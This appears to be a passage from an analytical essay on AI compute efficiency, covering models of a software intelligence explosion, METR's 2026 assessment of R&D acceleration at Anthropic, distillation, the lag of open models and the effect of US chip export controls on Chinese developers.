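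Josephson thinks large experiments matter more, because the most valuable advances show their benefit only with a lot of compute. Tom Davidson has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed although few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that the leading companies' "small" experiments now run on dozens or hundreds of H100s. The transformer's history partly supports both views. Its inventors showed its promise with little compute, but how far its advantage would grow became clear only with much larger runs.

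The remaining question is how well more researchers, human or automated, could make up for a lack of experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If research labour L and experiment compute X have equal weight, research output is

R = (½ × X^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows what happens to output when the compute for experiments stays the same.

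| σ | Output with 10 times the researchers | Output with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (researchers can't replace experiments) | 1x | 1x |
| 0.61 | 2.1x | 3.0x |
| 1 | 3.2x | No limit |
| Infinite (they replace them perfectly) | 5.5x | No limit |

The available estimates don't settle which row is right. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that Whitfill and Wu's (2025) estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, depending on the method.

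### Automated research with fixed compute

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI, and the number of chips stays fixed. Better efficiency then supplies more research: if each automated researcher needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many. Whether this makes progress speed up depends on a ratio called r:

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

Here, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles. If r is 1, doubling research input doubles efficiency, which is just enough to double research input again. If r is above 1, each doubling of research input raises efficiency by more than the next doubling requires, so progress accelerates without any new chips, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of researchers grows, and progress slows.

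For example, suppose the first doubling of accumulated research takes a year. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, that is 0.71 times as long, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into 3.4 years, though some physical limit would stop the process first. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, and the fifth takes 2.3 years.

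Researchers estimate r from a period when people did the work. Ho and Whitfill found that OpenAI's staff grew by about 0.85 log points, or 2.3x, a year. With efficiency improving 3x a year, r is ln 3/0.85 = 1.3. If 1.5x of that 3x came from growing training runs, as in the example at the start of this section, efficiency at fixed compute would improve only 2x a year. Then r would be ln 2/0.85 = 0.8, which would imply a slowdown instead of an explosion.

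A shortage of experiments would raise the threshold for r. If σ is 1 and labour and experiment compute have equal weight, doubling the number of automated researchers multiplies research input by only √2. Efficiency must then double twice for every doubling of research input, so r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling no matter how many researchers the chips can run, and progress must eventually slow unless AI reduces the need for experiments.

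### How much scale inflates r

Davidson accepts that scale-dependent gains make r look too high, but argues that the error is small. Its size depends on how much compute grows between a method's invention and its measurement. In his hypothetical example, mixture of experts gives a gain of 1.1x at 10^20 FLOP and 4x at 10^25. If the gain follows a power law in compute, it is 1.8x at 10^22 FLOP. A developer that adopts the method at 10^22 and measures it at 10^25 will record 4x, which overstates the original gain by a factor of 2.2 because the runs are larger. If compute had grown only threefold in between, the gain would have been overstated by a factor of 1.13.

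He thinks companies make comparisons of the second kind. In another invented example, a company trains one model with its 2025 recipe on 10^25 FLOP and another with its 2026 recipe on 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The old recipe would need 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the company reports a gain of 10^26/(3 × 10^25), or about 3x. To remove the effect of scale, it should also train a model with the 2026 recipe on 10^25 FLOP. If the old recipe needs 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5x.

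With the unrounded 3.3x and staff growth of 0.85 log points, the correction lowers r from 1.4 to 1.1. This change is small compared with the disagreement over how fast efficiency improves each year, but it brings r most of the way to the threshold. The numbers are invented, and a recipe that depends more strongly on scale would need a larger correction.

Davidson's reply works best for comparisons between successive recipes. When both recipes include an older method, its growing advantage mostly cancels out. That advantage doesn't cancel in studies that compare recent models with a much older reference, such as the LSTM, so an r calculated from those studies' rates could be far too high for a world with fixed compute.

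If compute stopped growing, developers could still train large models. A company that can already train at 10^26 FLOP would still benefit from methods that work only at that scale. But the advantage of those methods would stop growing, and the company would have enough compute for only a few full-size tests of new ideas.

### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a single r leaves out capability, which the paper defines as the share of research tasks that AI can perform. It defines efficiency as the output per unit of compute on those tasks. Capability matters separately because adding more weak researchers can't always make up for the lack of a strong one.

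If only efficiency improves, automated tasks come to need almost no compute, but people still have to do the other tasks, and those limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the total supply of automated research doesn't grow. An explosion therefore requires both returns to exceed 1.

The efficiency return is the r defined above, applied to running models instead of training them, because running models supplies the automated researchers. The paper pools one rate based on the prices of open-weight models with three rates for training, and estimates that efficiency grows 0.92 log points, or 2.5x, a year. Research staff grew 0.86 log points a year, so the return is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

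The capability return uses METR's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that a model completes half the time:

r_C = (k × s × g_h) / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

Here g_h is the growth of the time horizon, 1.93 log points a year, or a doubling every 131 days. The share s of this growth that comes from better software is 0.46, and g_R is the growth of research staff. The parameter k describes how quickly long tasks become rare. At the paper's value of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before, so a human-only share of 50% would fall to 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. The elasticity σ, in this case between research tasks, is 0.61. The result is about 3.5, well above the threshold.

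The 95% intervals are wide, running from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. In a simulation that drew all inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 draws. The ranges reflect only published estimates, so the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, as the paper stresses.

The efficiency rate alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85% of the draws with the fastest fifth of efficiency rates and in none of those with the slowest fifth. The break-even rate is e^0.86, or 2.4x a year. Ho and colleagues' estimate from text loss is just above that, at 2.7x, but their interval extends well below and above the break-even rate.

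Other published central estimates of r range from 0.83, based on computer chess, to 1.89, based on language models. These are also close enough to 1 that better measurements of efficiency could change the conclusion.

The model leaves out compute for training and experiments, so a shortage of either could stop an explosion even if both conditions hold. It also relies on a smooth relation between task length and automation. According to the paper, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between capability and efficiency but focus on how strongly research output responds to each input. Their approach needs fewer assumptions about tasks but makes less use of historical data.

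### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. In passages thezvi quotes, they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

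Since October 2025, scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

If that is right, efficiency must have accelerated far more than the index did. Suppose effective compute had been growing 15x a year, with 5x from compute and 3x from efficiency, and that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, effective compute would have to grow 15^1.9 = 170x a year. With compute still growing 5x, efficiency would have to improve 34x a year. If the index rose only 1.3 times as fast, efficiency would have to improve just 7x a year, so the result depends heavily on the exact size of the acceleration. The starting rates used here are for the whole field, not for Anthropic.

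That size is less certain than the main interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog post about the report, gives a range of 1.1x to 2.9x across different methods of analysis, and an estimate of 1.4x when METR included models from all developers. The result also depends on unreleased models. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7x, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models.

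Infobae also reports that METR thinks the estimate may be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suspects that Anthropic's index contains more coding and long computer tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the high end. A company that concentrates on coding could therefore show a larger acceleration on its own index.

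### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If so, a company progressing at twice its old pace would still progress at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited by Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding can be partly reconciled with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

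Employees reported much larger effects. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these informal polls very little weight. Even if the estimates were accurate, the company would speed up less than its employees. If staff work takes half the time needed to improve a model and waiting for experiments takes the other half, making the staff work 12 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8.

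METR saw no sign that experiment compute, training compute, data or a lack of new methods would seriously hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months. That counts against the idea that experiments already tightly limit progress. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in its conclusion.

Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster, so outsiders can't check most of it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own and accepts that the redactions make them harder to verify. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found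 that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

A doubled pace doesn't show that r is above 1, because Anthropic's compute was still growing and people were still directing the research. Testing whether r is above 1 would require measuring how much faster efficiency improved for a given increase in research input, with compute held constant.

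### Benchmarks and real research work

Naam argues that benchmark indices greatly overstate what AI can do in actual research. Forecasters often convert an ECI score into a time horizon, using a rule of thumb that five points double the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. Naam compares these horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. In that data, the 80% horizon was only about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he corrected for faulty or ambiguous tasks, and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons converted from ECI scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

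Some of this gap is expected, because METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to 10 times faster. The rest is probably because real work is messier than benchmarks, which favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) also report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

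A gap of 33x is about five doublings, so if the horizon for real work doubled every four to seven months, as METR's has, it would reach the predicted length in roughly two to three years. Naam's more important claim is that it is growing more slowly than that. He finds that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal tasks grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart, so the gap widened. This evidence covers only four months at one company, but if the trend continues, the capability return of 3.5 is too high, because it assumes that research tasks become automated as fast as METR's horizon grows.

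Naam's data come from other companies and measure whether AI can finish a task alone, so they don't directly contradict METR's findings at Anthropic. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, and an assistant that reliably handles only short tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time. The measured pace at Anthropic is therefore more relevant to a forecast of the next year, while the success rate on long, messy tasks matters more to a forecast of fully automated research. So far, that success rate gives less support for a rapid explosion.

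## How efficiency gains change the position of developers

More efficient architectures and training methods let small developers do what only large ones could do before, but large developers can use them too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance, because it takes less compute. The performance effect is that a given amount of compute reaches a higher level, so the developers with the most compute still get to new capabilities first. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020) had earlier described the same two effects for training data.

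Pilz and colleagues measure performance per dollar, which includes gains from cheaper chips as well as from better architectures and training methods. In one of their examples, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Almost anyone could then afford to train such a classifier, but OpenAI had already spent at least $4.6 million training GPT-3.

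### A leader and a follower

Suppose a leading developer trains with 10^27 FLOP and a follower with 10^25, and a new recipe multiplies effective compute by 10 at the follower's budget. The table gives effective compute relative to the old recipe. The last column uses Ho and colleagues' benchmark scale, on which capability rises by 0.168 × ln(effective compute) and GPT-5 is 1.05 points above GPT-4.

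| Case | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Ratio | FLOP the follower needs to match the leader's old model | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the old recipe | 10^27 | 10^25 | 100 | 10^27 | 0.77 |
| Both use the new recipe | 10^28 | 10^26 | 100 | 10^26 | 0.77 |
| The leader keeps the new recipe secret | 10^28 | 10^25 | 1,000 | 10^27 | 1.16 |
| Both use the new recipe, and its gain grows with scale | 3.2 × 10^28 | 10^26 | 320 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 0.97 |

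Suppose a leading developer has 100 times the computing budget of a follower, and a new method makes training ten times more efficient. If both use the method, the ratio stays at 100, but the follower now needs only ten times its budget to match the leader's old model, instead of 100 times. If the leader keeps the method secret, its advantage grows and the follower still needs 100 times its budget to match that model.

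In the last row, the multiplier grows as C^0.25, as in the earlier example with exponents of 0.08 and 0.10. The leader has 100 times the follower's compute, so its multiplier is 100^0.25 = 3.2 times as large. This widens the gap between them, but the recipe also brings the follower closest to matching the leader's old model, because the follower's multiplier rises as it scales up. A method can therefore both strengthen the leader and speed up the spread of existing capabilities.

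The gap in effective compute between two developers can also be expressed as time. If both developers' effective compute grows 15x a year, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's effective compute is ln 100/ln 15 ≈ 1.7 years behind, and one with a tenth is about 10 months behind.

The value of such a gap depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues point out that software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from further progress and followers catch up. In algorithmic trading, a tiny advantage over a rival can bring in most of the profit. Leaders can also keep customers after losing their technical advantage, for instance by building a model into software that people already use.

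### Where the savings go

Amodei argues that leading developers use efficiency gains to train more capable models rather than to train the same models for less money. If they did the latter, followers would catch up quickly. In his illustration, a $10 million model solves 40% of some set of coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. A 2x multiplier would let a company reach 40% for $5 million, but he expects the company to keep spending at least $10 million because a more capable model is worth so much more.

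He therefore saw DeepSeek-V3 as an ordinary point on a falling cost curve. If costs fall about 4x a year, and DeepSeek's model was also about 2x behind the American ones on the scaling curve, it should have cost about an eighth as much as American models developed a year earlier. He wrote that American companies would soon apply the same ideas and still spend billions.

Total spending since then supports Amodei's point about reinvestment. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. GPT-5 is only a partial exception, because although its training run was probably smaller, OpenAI's total research compute still grew. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter export controls, so he had an interest in playing down DeepSeek's achievement. His point about reinvestment holds up without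 playing it down, but assumes that investors will keep paying.

### Whether new methods favour large developers

Gundlach and colleagues conclude from their experiments on scale dependence that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than small ones. On their fitted curves, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would have a reducible loss 36% above the leader's with LSTMs (100^0.067 = 1.36) and 53% above it with modern transformers (100^0.093 = 1.53), though with transformers both losses would be lower and the difference in nats smaller. Applying these curves to the budgets in the table means extrapolating to billions of times the compute of the largest experiment, so only the direction of the change deserves any trust.

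That result also mostly concerns a switch that every serious developer made years ago. Today's rivals are affected more by whether the gains from the newest methods depend on scale, and the evidence on that is mixed. The gains from model growth and the boundary operator rose with compute, while Muon's advantage shrank in several tests.

Sanderson and colleagues class mixtures of experts and sparse attention as compute-dependent. They say mixtures of experts help most above about 10^23 FLOP, where a developer can spread many experts over many chips. If they are right, a shortage of chips would slow the methods that Chinese developers rely on most. But training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so DeepSeek evidently had enough compute to benefit. The threshold matters more for a university group with a budget of 10^21 FLOP.

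Some small developers claim that efficiency can replace a large cluster. Magic writes that, without 100,000 chips, efficiency was its only way to compete in pretraining. If its claimed multiplier of more than 10x holds, Magic could match the open-weight developers it compared itself with using a tenth of their compute. But finding the recipe also took a lot of compute. Magic's early attempts at larger models kept failing, and many ideas that improved tiny models didn't help large ones, so the team had to keep testing at scale.

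Its advantage also shrinks after pretraining. Its largest model scored 72% on private competition problems, compared with 98% for Claude 5.1 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra, which presumably had far more reinforcement learning. Efficient methods may have let it pretrain without a large cluster, but these scores are no evidence that such methods can do the same for the rest of training.

### How fast methods spread

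A published method can spread quickly among developers, as Muon did. It was added to the nanoGPT speedrun in October 2024, and nine months later Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, trained with a variant of it. GLM-4.5, also trained with Muon, followed within weeks, and DeepSeek used Muon for V4, released in April 2026.

Other methods took far longer to be adopted. Sanderson and colleagues trace modern mixtures of experts to a 2017 paper, seven years before DeepSeek-V3. They trace sparse attention to a 2019 paper, six years before V3.2, DeepSeek's first model with its own sparse attention. Both methods were public, but mixtures of experts needed software that could spread experts over many chips, and sparse attention saves little until texts get long. Muon could replace AdamW with much less rebuilding. These dates cover only documented models, and OpenAI or Anthropic may have used any of these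 methods earlier.

Developers have become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They think efficiency gains at the leading companies now spread mainly when employees change jobs.

The movement of researchers between companies doesn't clearly favour followers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that researchers move in both directions and that the richest companies can pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. Companies with plenty of compute also read the papers of those with little. OpenAI, like everyone else, can use the methods DeepSeek publishes while keeping its own methods to itself, so over time this exchange favours the companies that publish least.

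Knowing that something works still helps others repeat it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months, and several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But Epoch AI notes that even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the rival would keep improving. MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need to do research.

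### Distillation

Followers can also train on the outputs of a leader's model, which helps them more than it helps the leader. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel uses this to explain why followers stay so close to the leaders. He thinks better data drives most progress, and anyone can extract data from a model that is open to the public. Outsiders can't extract settings, training tricks or small improvements to the architecture that way. If these drove most progress, he argues, catching up would be harder than it has been.

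His experiment with Han, in which data produced larger gains than recipes, fits this explanation. The short lag alone is weaker evidence, because followers also learn tricks from papers and each other, as the spread of Muon shows. Followers may also look closer to the leaders on benchmarks than they are.

Tests show that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a given score, but the reduction varies by benchmark. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on outputs from its reasoning model R1. Epoch AI estimates that without distillation, the Qwen models would have needed several times more pretraining compute to reach the same scores on GPQA Diamond, and orders of magnitude more on the mathematics test MATH. There is less evidence from broader sets of benchmarks. The open model Olmo 3 beat its best open rivals of similar size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation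 was only one part of its recipe, so 6x is an upper bound on distillation's contribution.

The extra training takes little compute. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and training a model with 32 billion parameters on them takes 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) = 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/4,000 of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. The follower still has to pretrain the smaller model, which loses much of R1's ability if it is too small. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, while the distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

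Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but does not close it. Distilled models often do worse on tasks outside the benchmarks, and developers who use distillation still need their own reinforcement learning for broad reasoning skills. Leading developers can also withhold their best models or block suspicious customers.

By late 2026, the leaders were doing more to block distillation. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (now also called Z.ai). One source said better safeguards had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Another said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot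 AI, which had turned to models from Google and Meta instead.

This supports Patel's view that access to a leader's outputs matters, but it doesn't show how much of the followers' progress came from that access. Moonshot AI denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits architectural changes instead.

### The lag of open models

Epoch AI measures the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones with its capability index, the ECI. In October 2025, it put the average lag since January 2023 at three months, or about 7 ECI points. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points.

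The estimated lag of open models behind the leading model depends on what counts as catching up. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model and finds the latest date when the leading model was not significantly better. An open model meets this standard if it beats the leading one in at least 5% of recalculations with randomly resampled benchmark scores. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the lag from four months to six. The gap in points suggests an even longer lag, since it is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

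Both versions probably make open models look closer to the best closed models than they are, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies don't always release their best systems. Chinese developers make most of the strongest open models, but some Chinese models are closed. On the same index, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

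These lags are shorter than the compute gap would suggest. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If effective compute grows 15x a year, a tenfold gap should produce a lag of 10 months, but the lags of four to seven months correspond to gaps of only 2.5x to 4.9x. Something seems to have made up the remaining factor of two to four, and distillation might contribute about that much. This calculation is crude and depends on the assumed growth rate. At 6x a year, the unexplained factor would be 3.5 to 5.5. Some of the unexplained factor may also only reflect training aimed at benchmarks.

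A comparison of Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5 gives a similar result. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the index in January 2026, close to the 150.0 of GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as much. Efficiency gains of 3x a year would explain only a factor of 1.7 in the time between the two releases. But the compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap widely.

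### What export controls did to Chinese developers' methods

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so Chinese developers are the best available test of how far efficiency can replace compute. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek became famous, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be accelerating China's progress, because engineers with few chips were finding ways to use them better. Amodei replied in effect that DeepSeek hadn't been short of chips. It reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had.

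DeepSeek and Moonshot AI build very sparse models with attention methods that need less compute, which is consistent with their shortage of chips. Epoch AI suggests that a company with little compute has more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while a failed experiment wastes more in a very large run. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because NVIDIA, which makes the chips, also built Nemotron 3 Ultra as a mixture of experts. Nobody can compare the closed American models, because their developers don't publish the designs.

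A shortage of computing power also affected how Chinese companies released their models. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes slow responses and dropped connections in mid-2025, when Moonshot AI acknowledged complaints that Kimi K2 was slow. Publishing the weights lets companies with better access to Nvidia chips run the model for customers the developer can't serve.

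### How far efficiency made up for the shortage

Until late 2026, America's chip controls restricted China's compute much less than the rules on sales suggest. Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips in other countries and smuggled others into China. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, that remote access supplied nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth.

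In January 2025, Amodei expected the gap in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of clusters. By April 2026, Epoch AI saw a somewhat larger gap in training compute but guessed that the overall compute gap had hardly changed. The steady lag until then therefore shows what efficiency and distillation can do against a roughly constant compute disadvantage, but not what they could do against a growing one.

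Restrictions tightened on 19 November 2026, when an American rule began requiring licences to rent large amounts of overseas compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second each and 40% utilisation, 750 chips deliver about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. That is nearly enough to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but V4-Pro would take about a year. If training recipes become 3x more efficient each year, the same chips could train a model to match V4-Pro in 90 days about 16 months later, but the leading developers will also have improved their models by then.

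If China lost all remote access, it would still have about three-quarters of its compute. Making up the loss would take an efficiency multiplier of 1.33x, or about three months of progress at 3x a year. If it also lost its smuggled chips, it would need 1.8x, or more than six months of progress. But efficiency gains used to replace lost compute can't also go into better models, and a single company may lose a far larger share of its compute than the country as a whole.

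Moonshot AI is such a company, because it rents most of its training compute and prefers foreign providers. A source in The Business Times said Moonshot expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas access completely, which could delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on an existing base of 750 billion parameters and says a new design makes it as good as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, it is the kind of substitution Brookings had in mind. Yet Z.ai was still trying to train GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters.

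Assessments of the gap worsened within a few months. In August 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in the trade publication Tom's Hardware, carried a forecast of a possible nine-month lag. It also cited an Epoch AI comparison that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. That is about the average since 2023, so the measured gap had not yet clearly widened.

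### Why compute still matters

Kyle Chan of Brookings expects limits on distillation to affect post-training and intermediate releases first, and limits on remote compute to have a major impact on the pretraining runs behind flagship models, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Developers also need compute for experiments and reinforcement learning, even when the final pretraining run is efficient. Popular models need still more compute to serve their users, and in June 2026 Epoch AI reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

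According to Hindustan Times, the small companies DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are unprofitable and must keep releasing new models to raise funds, so a delay could threaten their survival. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other income, are believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips, and get first access to the best Chinese chips. Even so, Tencent has said that its training will slow.

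Companies that build products on existing models have much less to lose. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology firm, told The Straits Times in *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that few such companies train their own models, and that those that do don't need the most advanced chips. Open weights give these companies the access effect without a training run.

Chinese chips could change the position of developers who train models. These chips are still scarce, and only about a fifth of the advanced memory that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT makes for AI chips is usable. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that 2027 will be critical for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.
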